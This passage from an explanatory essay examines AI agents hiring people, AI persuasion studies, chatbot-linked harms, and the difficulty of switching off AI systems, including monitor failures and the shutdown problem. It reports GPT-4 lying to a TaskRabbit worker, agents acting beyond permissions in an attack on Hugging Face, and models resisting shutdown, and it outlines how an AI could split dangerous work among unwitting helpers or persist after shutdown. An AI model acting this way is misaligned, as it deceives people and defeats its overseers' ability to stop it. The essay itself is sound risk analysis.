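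Newer models and better tools helped a great deal. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a follow-up published that December, reported that loss-making weeks had largely disappeared and that the business had expanded to New York and London. Much of the improvement came from making Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting them. But Claudius remained easy to fool. It was ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead until somebody pointed out that a 1958 law bans such contracts. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that employee as a security officer for $10 an hour, which was below California's minimum wage, though it had no authority to hire anyone. Wall Street Journal reporters also tested it. OECD's *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials* (2025) reports that users across offices and newsrooms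 talked the vending agents into more than $1,000 of losses.

Even in the second phase, Anthropic did not let Claudius make payments itself, so a person had to check each purchase. That is a good safeguard against wrong payments, but it works only as long as the operator chooses to keep it.

### Clerks, baristas and couriers

Andon Labs dropped that safeguard in 2026. It leased a shop in San Francisco and gave an agent called Luna, which also runs on Claude, a corporate credit card and a $100,000 budget. Luna hired two full-time workers. The company also set up a café in Stockholm with an AI manager. Fortune (2026) reported that when the café needed a barista, the lead agent advertised the job, screened applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made the offers.

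Luna still had a good deal of human help. Andon's staff helped with the lease and the permits, according to SFist (2026). Andon Labs is the workers' legal employer and guarantees their pay. When Luna recommended dismissing one of the workers, humans reviewed the decision, as The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reported. SFist also reported that Luna had not told the candidates at interview that an AI would be their only boss.

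The results were unimpressive. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), quoting reports from SFGATE and IEEE Spectrum, says the $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000 by September. Luna kept mistaking an electrical cover in the floor for a loose coaster and asking a clerk to remove it. The same clerk sometimes ignored its requests to check something in the back, because that would have left the shop unattended. In Stockholm, the agent ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When it suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, the staff replied that the eggs would probably explode. Willison (2026) relays the story in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* and adds that the baristas put the strangest orders on a shelf where customers could see them.

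These episodes are funny, but they also support the sceptic's view. Human helpers can see what is happening and use their own judgement, as the baristas did when they prevented a small explosion.

Other agents hire strangers through RentAHuman, a website where more than 776,000 people had signed up to do tasks by July 2026, by the platform's own count. The agents usually act for a company or a developer, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026). But Reece Rogers, a WIRED reporter who signed up, earned nothing in two days, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*. He offered his services for $5 an hour, and no agent contacted him. He then applied for jobs himself. One agent offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing materials to Anthropic, and sent him ten messages in 24 hours when he hesitated.

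AI agents can already recruit people and direct their physical work. In all these cases a company supplied the money, and Luna spent more than it took in. An agent that had to pay wages from its own earnings would have failed by now, but one working for a criminal or spending stolen money wouldn't need to make a profit.

### Ten minutes of argument

Money is not much use with someone who thinks the job is wrong, unless the program can also change their mind. Most experiments on AI persuasion ask people for their opinion, let them talk to an AI, and then ask for it again.

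In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues set up 600 short online debates with 900 participants, on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant argued an assigned side against either another person or GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. Some opponents received six facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

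When GPT-4 had the personal facts, the odds that a participant ended up agreeing more with the opponent were 81% higher than in debates between two people who had no such facts. The margin of error was wide, from 26% to 161%. An 81% increase in the odds means that GPT-4 was more persuasive in about 64% (1.81/2.81) of comparisons between a debate against it and a debate against a human, leaving out ties. It does not mean that GPT-4 changed 64% of people's minds. Without the personal facts, its advantage was small enough to be due to chance.

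The gap between GPT-4 with the personal facts and GPT-4 without them is not statistically significant (P = 0.07). The paper originally concluded that the facts made the difference, but in September 2026 *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reported a calculation error.

A much larger study also suggests that personal information matters less than people fear. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. After an average of nine minutes, one version of GPT-4o had moved participants' agreement with a statement by almost 12 points on a scale from 0 to 100, relative to a control group. Between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later. Giving models personal information about participants added less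 than half a point on average.

The *Science* study gives some reason to doubt that a far more intelligent AI would be irresistibly persuasive, at least for the models it covers. Its trend line predicts that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add only 1.6 points. Training specifically for persuasion worked better. The researchers had a model write at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and a second model picked the one it predicted would shift the person's opinion most. This added 2.3 points to the 7.3 that open-weight models achieved without it. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model could try the same thing.

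Humans fared worse in the newest comparison with AI. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, could research them on paid time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, while the AI models moved opinions by 4.6 points more than that. Eight hours of coaching, in which debaters could see what the AI would have written in their place, narrowed the gap but did not close it.

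The AI's advantage over coached debaters disappeared when its replies were limited to human length and speed. Without those limits, the models wrote almost 300 words in under a second, and a conversation contained about 37 checkable claims. With them, the number of claims fell to about 12. The advantage seems to come mostly from the quantity of material. That is less alarming than a secret technique for controlling minds, but no human can write that much that fast.

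### From opinions to signatures

Someone can change their opinion about nuclear weapons without acting on it, so whether people act matters more to the claim that software is harmless.

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could persuade people to sign real petitions. The model talked to each participant for about seven minutes on average and was instructed to get them to sign without revealing that aim. A signature counted only if the participant entered their name and email address and submitted the form. In the first experiment, in September 2025, the conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points compared with a chat about a neutral topic, or about one extra signature for every eight conversations. In the second, in March 2026, the increase was 19.7 points, or about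 one extra signature for every five conversations. The second experiment used some different petitions and new strategies, so the larger effect does not show that models had become more persuasive.

The conditions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the two effects were essentially uncorrelated. Giving people facts about the issue worked well for changing opinions, but it was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures. Opinions shifted mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the additional signatures came mainly from people who already had. So a large shift in a survey is poor evidence that an AI could get somebody to act. But a system looking for helpers would not have to convert anybody, because it could find people who are already sympathetic and urge them to act.

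The 2026 study with the debaters also tested donations. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Professional canvassers, whose firm had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity, increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, while Claude increased it by 21.3 pence. When the researchers followed up about four and a half months later, neither conversation had any detectable effect on a new donation. The effects on opinion had also mostly faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 for the AI models over five to ten months. This fading makes it harder for an AI to build a loyal following, but an AI could still persuade someone to act before the conversation ends.

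### Claims that nobody checks

Persuasion comes close to deception when the arguments are false. In the *Science* study, the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. In the debater study, false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants could hardly tell the difference. The share of an opponent's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of only 0.05 with participants' feeling that the opponent had lied or made things up. The models may simply have been wrong, without any intent to deceive, but a helper who acts on a false claim is still misled.

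OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 describes a more direct case. In a safety test, the model asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to run errands, to solve one of the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. The model falsely said that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. Researchers had set up the test and helped the model use the website, so it did not recruit the worker unaided.

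### People who miss a model

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with a newer model. So many users protested, some describing the loss of a friend or partner, that the company restored the old model for paying customers within days. OpenAI withdrew it six months later, in February 2026, despite more petitions, saying that only about 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. GPT-4o does not seem to have organised the protests or petitions. People campaigned for it because they liked it.

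Some lawsuits over deaths also involve attachment to chatbots. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which offers chatbots with invented personalities, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. She alleged that he had become dependent on one of its chatbots and that it had drawn him into an abusive relationship. In August 2025 the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death.

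These are allegations. A judge allowed Garcia's case to proceed in 2025, and the companies involved agreed to settle in January 2026. Neither the ruling nor the settlement established what caused the death. The conversations are real, but it is very hard to know what would have happened without them. If the families are right, text alone contributed to the deaths of two children, and the claim that software is harmless is false even for a chatbot with no tools. Neither case is about a person acting on an AI's behalf.

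On Christmas Day 2021, a 19-year-old man entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. He had exchanged thousands of messages with a companion chatbot that he regarded as his girlfriend. When he told it that he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed. Police stopped him before he hurt anyone, and he was later sentenced to nine years. He was mentally ill and wanted revenge for a colonial massacre, so the chatbot probably didn't give him the idea, but it encouraged a plan that almost any human friend would have reported.

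### A hundred reports for every helper

Participants in the petition and donation studies were paid to sit through the conversation, and the studies measured only small acts. Signing a petition, for example, takes a minute and hurts nobody. No experiment shows that an AI can talk an ordinary person into doing something dangerous, and no ethics committee would approve an experiment that tried to. People can also refuse, and some will call the police.

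How much this protects anyone depends on what the helper knows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI openly asks strangers to help with a killing, and that one in 100,000 agrees and one in 1,000 reports it. On average, a hundred people report it for every one who helps, so the chance that it finds a helper before the first report is about 1%. Asking more people doesn't improve this chance, because it also produces more reports.

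Now suppose that the AI splits the work into ten jobs that each look innocent. Half of the people it asks accept, and one in 1,000 finds the request suspicious enough to report. The chance of filling any one job before somebody reports it is 0.5/0.501, or about 99.8%. The chance of filling all ten is 0.998 to the tenth power, or about 98%. The people in this example are no worse than those in the first, but they know less about what they are helping to do, like a courier who agrees to deliver flowers and doesn't look inside the box.

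Human plotters have paid people to act for them. In 2017 two women smeared a nerve agent on the face of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at Kuala Lumpur airport, and he died soon afterwards. Both women said they thought they were being filmed for a prank show that men had been paying them to appear in. Malaysian prosecutors eventually dropped the murder charges against both.

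But those men knew the whole plan and had the poison, and an AI would need both too. Splitting a dangerous project into harmless-looking pieces takes careful planning, and an agent that orders eggs for a café without a stove would probably struggle with it. This limit may not last long, since Claudius went from steady losses to mostly profitable weeks within a year. Some pieces are also harder to disguise than a sealed package, which a stranger will carry without asking questions. For example, a laboratory that supplies dangerous viruses is supposed to question anyone who requests them closely.

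The number of helpers an AI would need depends on the harm. One may be enough to cause a single death, or to connect a machine that its operators have kept off the internet. So far, the evidence supports only the claim that an AI without a body can get people to do ordinary jobs for it. It doesn't show that an AI could recruit people who understood that they were helping to kill on a large scale, and it is even further from showing that an AI could keep enough people working for it to kill everyone.

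Individual workers are probably the wrong people to rely on for spotting a dangerous project, because each sees only their own job. A marketplace or a bank can see that the same account has paid for ten odd jobs in a week.

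## What does it take to switch an AI system off?

Switching off an AI system is often easy. A company that runs a model on its own servers can stop it by cutting the servers' power or disconnecting them from the network. Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* quotes Michael Vermeer, who led RAND's study of extinction, as saying a local switch is probably trivial to make: "You literally unplug a cable." Vermeer thought local measures could be enough for the incidents that had happened by September 2026.

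It is true that a model stops when its chips lose power, however intelligent its answers are. But Vermeer's example of pulling a cable assumes that somebody has already found the machine and is allowed to unplug it. Vermeer called doing the same on a global scale "an almost impossible thing to do".

### Five conditions

For a switch to prevent serious harm, five things have to happen:

1. Someone notices that a system is doing something dangerous, and knows which system it is.
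2. Someone with the authority to stop it decides to do so.
3. They can reach every running copy.
4. The stop takes effect before the harm does.
5. The system stays off.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of these five conditions has a 0.95 probability of holding. If they are independent, the chance that all five hold is 0.95 to the fifth power, or about 0.77, so the switch fails almost one time in four. If the failures tend to coincide, the chance that all five hold is higher, up to 0.95. To be 99% sure that the switch will work, if the conditions are independent, someone needs to be about 99.8% sure of each one.

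The real figures depend on the system. Dangerous behaviour is hard to notice when it looks like ordinary work, and the decision to stop a system is harder when many people rely on it. Back-ups and copies make it harder to reach every part of the system, which can restart from a single missed copy. Engineers add some of these features because customers want reliable services. An AI that tried to stay on would make several of the conditions harder to meet at once, but all five can fail even if it doesn't try.

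### A model in its owner's data centres

An AI system is easiest to switch off when a company runs its own model on computers it controls. Even then, unplugging one machine may not stop it. Large online services usually have a supervising program that checks every few seconds whether each copy of the software is running. If a copy has stopped, the program starts another, perhaps in a different building, so that a hardware failure doesn't interrupt the service. To shut the system down, an engineer has to set the supervising program to run zero copies, and can cut the power if that doesn't work.

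The weights are still on a disk after that, probably with back-ups, so a colleague could start the model again the next day. To keep it off, the company has to restrict access to the weights or delete every copy. One organisation can do all of this, and trained staff could probably stop the running copies in minutes. Hussein Abbass, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, divides AI systems into three levels of complexity. He considers an emergency stop possible in theory and in practice for the first level, a centralised system under its operator's full control, according to an AFP article published by RTL Today as *Debate over potential dangers* (2026).

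OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face shows how shutdown can fail even when the switch works. In late May 2026, an OpenAI team saw an agent doing things it was not allowed to do (Jackson and Ford, *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, 2026). On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about related activity, but the staff on call decided they did not need to stop the test (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). The intrusion into Hugging Face happened on 11 July.

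Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI could switch off the agents responsible, but it didn't find evidence that they were its own until three days later. It has since deactivated and quarantined the unreleased model that ran about 95% of them.

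Sceptics can fairly point out that the switch worked once people knew what to switch off, and that no one had to search the internet for the model. But it took people at least seven weeks from the first sign to learn what to switch off, and the attack had peaked a week before they did. The first, second and fourth conditions failed, even though the switch was available the whole time.

Identifying whose system is responsible may be even harder in an international crisis. In an exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants playing senior US security officials had to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They found that they needed to establish who was behind the attack to work out an international response.

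OpenAI has since required its responders to pause any activity that triggers an alert unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). This is sensible, because responders now have to stop the activity when they are unsure. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is encouraging, but it is easier to design an alarm for a past attack than for a future one.

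AI agents can also do a lot in thirty minutes. About 700 agents took part in the attack. If each took one action every ten seconds, together they would take 126,000 actions in half an hour.

Companies can shorten the delay by letting software trigger the shutdown. Refineries and chemical plants already have emergency systems that halt a process when conditions become hazardous (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, *AI Kill Switches*, 2026). In September 2026 Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, presented Sentry, a product that can isolate an agent within milliseconds of its crossing a security boundary, according to Lacsina in *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue*.

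Even an automatic stop that works in milliseconds is no use if the monitoring that should trigger it misses the problem. A refinery can measure the pressure in a tank and compare it with a safe limit, but there is no similar gauge for whether an AI agent is misbehaving. Anthropic tested its automated monitoring with 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times. Axios reports that the monitoring missed half of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight in every run. The evaluation organisation METR then spent three weeks attacking the system and found several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about, some of which Anthropic has fixed. These results concern one company's monitoring of an earlier model, and real misbehaviour may be clumsier than attacks that experts designed for a test.

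### An agent with access to other people's systems

Abbass's other two levels are decentralised. At these levels, AI programs have permission to act on other software, files or machines, and Abbass expects stopping everything to be much harder.

For example, suppose the agent that waters the tomatoes stops opening the valve itself each time and instead uses its access token to set up a schedule on the valve company's server, for ten minutes of water every morning at seven. If the owner then shuts the agent down, the valve still opens the next morning, because the server runs the schedule without the agent. Cancelling the token may not help either, since the server no longer needs permission to follow its own schedule. The owner has to know that the schedule exists and delete it.

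A business agent might leave behind hundreds of such things, including payment orders, new accounts and small programs running on rented servers. Most would be harmless and many useful. But stopping the agent's effects requires a complete list of them, and perhaps the help of every organisation involved. If 20 organisations act independently and each has a 95% chance of removing everything within an hour, the chance that all 20 manage it is only about 36%.

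Good records make an AI agent much easier to switch off. Salesforce's subsidiary MuleSoft sells a product called Agent Kill Switch, which lets an operator halt a single request, one agent or a whole company account, and blocks the credentials (passwords and tokens) that the agent needs. MuleSoft says the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it. Blocking credentials is useful because an agent without them can't do much on other people's systems. However, the product can presumably block only known credentials, not those for a new account that the agent has opened elsewhere.

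People can also try to stop an AI system in a way that doesn't work, as an accident in February 2026 showed. Summer Yue, the director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, was trying out OpenClaw, an agent that runs on a user's own computer, when it began deleting her emails in bulk. She ordered it to stop in messages from her phone, but the deletions continued. She had to run to the computer, in her words, "like I was defusing a bomb" (Krebs on Security, 2026). The deletions ended when she shut down the agent's processes on the machine, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*.

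A message telling an agent to stop is only another input to the model, so it works only if the model responds by stopping. Shutting down the process works whatever the model outputs. Of Yue's two methods, only the second was therefore a real off switch. The case partly supports the intuition that AI can be unplugged, since an expert with the machine in the next room did stop the agent. But she was too late to save some of the emails, and she couldn't have reached the machine in person if it had been in a distant data centre.

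### A file that anyone can download

The third case is an open-weight model that people all over the world have already downloaded. Its developer can take the file down, but nobody has a list of the copies on private servers and hard drives. Thierry Poibeau, an AI expert at France's National Centre for Scientific Research, told AFP that no single person controls AI as a whole. A model that a company guards closely could end up in the same position if somebody stole its weights.

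Computer worms, which are programs that copy themselves from one machine to another, are the best precedent for AI that is hard to switch off. Nicolas Papernot, who works on computer security at the University of Toronto, told AFP that whoever deploys an agent can normally stop it by denying it computing power. But if AI were used to spread a worm, people would have to stop every copy at the same time, on each device.

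Doing it simultaneously matters because a worm can spread again from any copies left. Suppose it is on 100,000 machines and a clean-up removes it from 99% of them. If the remaining 1,000 copies double every day, there will be 100,000 again within a week.

The Conficker worm appeared in 2008 and infected millions of computers. Companies and researchers took over the web addresses its creators would have used to send it orders, so it never did most of the damage people had feared. Six years later it was still on nearly a million machines. The WannaCry worm, which disrupted British hospitals in May 2017, tried to contact an unregistered web address before it spread, and stopped if it succeeded. Marcus Hutchins, a young security researcher, registered the address and, more or less by accident, largely stopped the worm from spreading within hours. This worked because every copy contained the same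 check, and versions without it soon appeared.

Large AI models are harder to spread than typical worms, though, because of their size and the hardware they need. A worm is usually a few megabytes or less, while a compressed version of DeepSeek-R1, a large open-weight model from 2025, takes up about 400 gigabytes, 100,000 times the size of a four-megabyte worm. Downloading the model takes about nine hours at 100 megabits per second, a reasonable home connection, and an ordinary laptop could neither store nor run it. A model of that size needs a server with several specialised chips, and whoever pays for the server has a good chance of noticing that it is busy.

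This is a strong objection to the idea of an AI hiding in everybody's laptop. It is weaker against an AI hiding among data centre servers, where large models are common and a connection a hundred times faster would cut the nine hours to about five minutes. Smaller models fit on a laptop, but they are less capable. An agent also doesn't need to carry its weights with it, since a small program on an infected machine can send its questions to a model elsewhere. This makes the agent much easier to spread, but it also gives defenders a single place to block its access to the model.

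To be safe, people only need to find and stop the copies running dangerous tasks, because weights stored on a hard drive do nothing until someone loads them onto a suitable computer. This is easier than erasing every copy of the model, but it has no definite end, because anyone who kept the weights can start a new copy years later.

### Stopping an AI everywhere at once

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examined what the United States could do if a dangerous AI had already spread around the world, or was about to. It considered only methods that might work globally and that one country could use alone at short notice. Three methods, all drastic, passed this first test.

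One option is to explode nuclear weapons in space. Each explosion sends out an electromagnetic pulse that can burn out electronics on the ground. The pulse is close to full strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land, or 15 million square kilometres, would take about 150 explosions. The pulses might still fail to disable the AI, because a building with metal walls and no windows weakens them tenfold, and large computing facilities may be well shielded. They would probably do more harm to the power grid, which people also depend on. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear attack and respond with their own.

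Another is to shut down the internet, which would at least stop the AI from spreading and coordinating its copies. Vermeer considers three ways to do it:

- Take down the servers at the top of the domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run these servers, and nine of them have their headquarters in the US. But other computers keep copies of the addresses, so most lookups would fail only after about a day, and an AI could use the numbers directly.
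- Make the largest network companies withdraw the routes that tell data where to go. Nearly all of them would have to do it at the same time, and most are probably outside the US.
- Physically disconnect the places where networks meet. There are more than 1,500 of these exchange points, and more than 600 undersea cables in use or planned. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some key groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private connections would remain.

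Shutting down the internet would also disconnect hospitals, banks and emergency services, and it would not remove the AI from any machine. People would still have to find and delete the copies, and they would have to organise the search without the internet.

The last option is to use other software against the AI. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", which would spread from machine to machine and use up the computing power the AI needs, and "hunter/killer" AI, which would find and delete its copies. Hunter/killer AI could run on whole data centres, while an escaped AI might have to steal computing power a little at a time. But hunter/killer AI would need enough independence to outwit a capable opponent, and people might then lose control of it. Vermeer considers this approach more promising than the others, but highly speculative.

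Vermeer's study concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable against an AI that has spread worldwide. This is a serious problem for the claim that people can turn off any AI, but the conclusion is narrower than it may sound. Vermeer assumes an AI that can survive without human maintainers, which no present system can do. The study also deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to data centres, and anything countries would have to arrange together beforehand. If a hundred governments had agreed on a plan, each could carry out a fairly easy local shutdown. Vermeer recommends this sort of preparation because there would be no time to negotiate once the crisis had begun.

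Nate Soares's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants governments to go further. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes an "off switch" that humanity would have to decide to create and could then use to halt AI development everywhere. Like Schmidt and Trump, MIRI puts its hopes in an off switch, but it is far more worried than they are and, unlike them, thinks nobody has built it yet.

### Chips that need permission to run

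Most switches require someone to act in an emergency. Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, suggested to Hall that engineers could reverse this by making every data-centre chip stop working unless it receives a message from the authorities each minute. The authorities could then shut the chips down by no longer sending the message. They would not need to find each copy of a dangerous model, because every copy running on such chips would stop within a minute.

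*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research organisation, describes a slower way to switch off AI chips. A protected component on each chip would check for a digital licence, renewed periodically by the manufacturer or a regulator, and would block the chip if the licence had expired. Some commercial hardware already works like this. The most advanced AI chips depend on suppliers in a few allied countries, so only those countries would have to agree to put the mechanism into all new ones.

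How quickly a regulator can shut down chips by refusing to renew their licences depends on the renewal period. If licences last 30 days and expire on different dates, a chip keeps running for an average of 15 days after the regulator stops renewing them. That may be fast enough to enforce export rules, which CNAS considers the most promising near-term use, but it is far too slow to stop an attack.

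A message every minute is fast enough for many purposes, but a chip that stops whenever a message is lost will sometimes stop by mistake. If one message in a million gets lost, a chip that is sent 525,600 messages a year will stop by mistake about once every two years, and a data centre with 100,000 chips will have roughly 144 false stops a day. Engineers would probably let a chip miss several messages before it stopped, which would give a dangerous system a few more minutes to run.

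The owner of a chip might also tamper with it. CNAS said that manufacturers had generally not designed existing protections to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. It estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop adequate ones. More than a year later, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) still listed protection against tampering, possibly by governments, as an open problem. An attacker who stole the secret key used to sign the licences could sign new ones without touching the chips.

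It also matters who sends the signal, because whoever can withhold it can switch off other people's hospitals and banks along with their AI. *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) proposes chips that would follow only rules that several parties had agreed on, with cryptography to stop any one party from changing them alone. This should make misuse harder, but could slow an emergency stop if the parties have to confer first. Frazier (2026) finds in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it is also dangerously unclear who would use ordinary kill switches and when.

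Current policy is much more modest. The Chip Security Act, a US bill, concerns checks on where chips are. The CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, points out that the bill's text says it does not require a kill switch. *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that in December 2026 Nvidia began to require cloud companies outside the US to run software that verifies its chips, to keep them out of restricted countries. Such checks can't stop a chip, but they could show the authorities which building it is in if they ever had to unplug it.

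## Would an AI system have reason to avoid being switched off?

Malware resists removal only because criminals wrote it that way. The worry about future AI is that a system could resist shutdown even though nobody designed it to, because staying on would help it achieve some other goal.

### Fetching the coffee

In 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro expected that even a robot that only plays chess would resist being switched off unless its designers took special care, because it can't win games while it is off. Conitzer's *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* quotes a shorter version of the argument from Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

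Suppose a robot always picks the plan that gives the best chance of delivering a cup of coffee. It succeeds 95% of the time if nobody interferes, but there is a 20% chance that somebody will switch it off on the way. If it leaves its off switch alone, the chance of delivering the coffee is 0.8 × 0.95, or 76%. If it disables the switch first, the chance is 95%. The robot will choose the second plan, even without any fear of death, if it can predict that someone may switch it off, has a way to prevent this, and has no goal except delivering the coffee. Its reason to stay on is called instrumental because staying on helps it achieve another goal.

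Now suppose that nine times out of ten the owner would notice the disabled switch and take the robot away. Disabling the switch gives only a 9.5% chance of coffee, so the robot does better by leaving the switch alone. A system can therefore have a reason to stay on and still not resist, because resisting would probably fail. This restraint is reassuring in a weak system, but much less so in one that people could not easily stop.

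### Does self-preservation have to evolve?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, and the psychologist Steven Pinker think this worry confuses machines with animals. People evolved a desire to stay alive because creatures that avoided danger left more descendants. AI systems did not evolve this way. Engineers decide what a system is for, and on this view it will protect itself only if they choose to build in a drive to do so. LeCun has also argued that engineers can give a machine further objectives that limit how it pursues the main one.

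The point about evolution seems right about fear, and it is a good reason to doubt that a clever enough machine must want to live. But it doesn't refute Omohundro's argument, which doesn't depend on such a desire. An electric car's route planner has no desire for electricity, but it adds charging stops to a long journey because the car can't arrive with an empty battery. Similarly, a good plan for almost any long task includes keeping the system on until the end.

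LeCun's point about further objectives is harder to answer. The philosopher David Thorstad develops a similar one in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), which distinguishes between what would help an agent and what the agent will do. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank, even if sure of getting away with it, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. The coffee robot might also have more than one goal. If it counts tampering with the switch as a loss equal to a fifth of a cup, disabling the switch is worth 0.95 − 0.2, or 0.75 cups, and leaving it alone is worth 0.76, so the robot leaves it alone by a narrow margin. If the task were worth a thousand cups, the same penalty would be too small to stop the robot from disabling the switch.

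The extinction argument also requires a system that would resist shutdown even when continuing to operate would lead to catastrophe. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that a catastrophe would ruin many of the goals a system might have. A robot built to serve coffee, for example, would gain little from a catastrophe that left nobody to serve. Bostrom's paperclip maker is an exception, but proponents of the argument would then have to show that training is likely to produce such systems.

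Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár tried to show something close to this in 2023. As Thorstad explains, they assumed that training determines what a system does only in situations that came up during training, and that every goal consistent with the training is equally likely. In a new situation, shutting down leads to one lasting outcome, while staying on may lead to many. If staying on could lead to ten such outcomes, and the system cares enough about the future, the chance that its goal favours shutdown is at most about 1 in 11.

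Thorstad rejects the assumption that all these goals are equally likely. Someone who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes will also leave an unattended albino snake alone, even though they could do many other things with it. AI models, too, carry over much of what they learn to unfamiliar cases. This is a good objection to the theorem, but a model might carry over most of what it learned and still not carry over what it learned about shutdown.

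In tests such as those in *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), current models usually stop when told to but sometimes carry on. However, Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* attributed similar behaviour in an earlier test to conflicting instructions rather than self-preservation.

### A robot that asks first

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) looked for a goal that would give a machine a positive reason to leave its off switch alone. They suggested that the machine should aim to benefit a particular person while being unsure what would benefit them.

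In their game, a robot considering an action has three choices. It can act at once, giving the human no chance to intervene. It can propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3, and only the human knows which.

| Robot's choice | Calculation | Average value |
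|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−10) | 4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for a human who never errs | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 | 7 |
| Wait for a human who errs 30% of the time | 0.7 × 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0.3 × (−10) | 4 |

The robot does best to wait for a faultless human's decision, because that human allows every good action and blocks every bad one. If the human presses the switch, the robot learns that the action was bad, and since it aims to benefit the human, it should stop. This works only because the human's decision depends on whether the action is good. If lightning switched the robot off at random half the time, waiting would be worth only 2, and the robot would do better to protect itself.

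A human who errs 30% of the time blocks some good actions and allows some bad ones, so waiting no longer has an advantage. If the human errs more often, the robot does better by acting without permission. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as here, the robot should wait only if the human is wrong less often than the robot would be by going ahead. A robot that is 99% sure of its action should wait only for a human who errs less than 1% of the time. A robot that is certain gains nothing by waiting, since both choices are worth 10 even if the human never errs. If the human errs 30% of the time, waiting is worth 3 less than acting. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, proved again, in a different model, that a machine will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human wants.

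Sometimes a machine should ignore the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, and say it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch. A superintelligence might be right to see adults in much the same way. As a machine becomes more reliable than the people supervising it, it has less reason to defer to them. But if it is confident and mistaken, it will ignore them when they most need to be able to stop it.

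Waiting may not be best even when the human never makes a foolish choice. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) gives an example about deleting files. The human's computer is equally likely to have an old or a new operating system, and the AI's code is equally likely to work only on the old one or only on the new one. Only the human knows which system the computer has, and only the AI knows which system its code works on.

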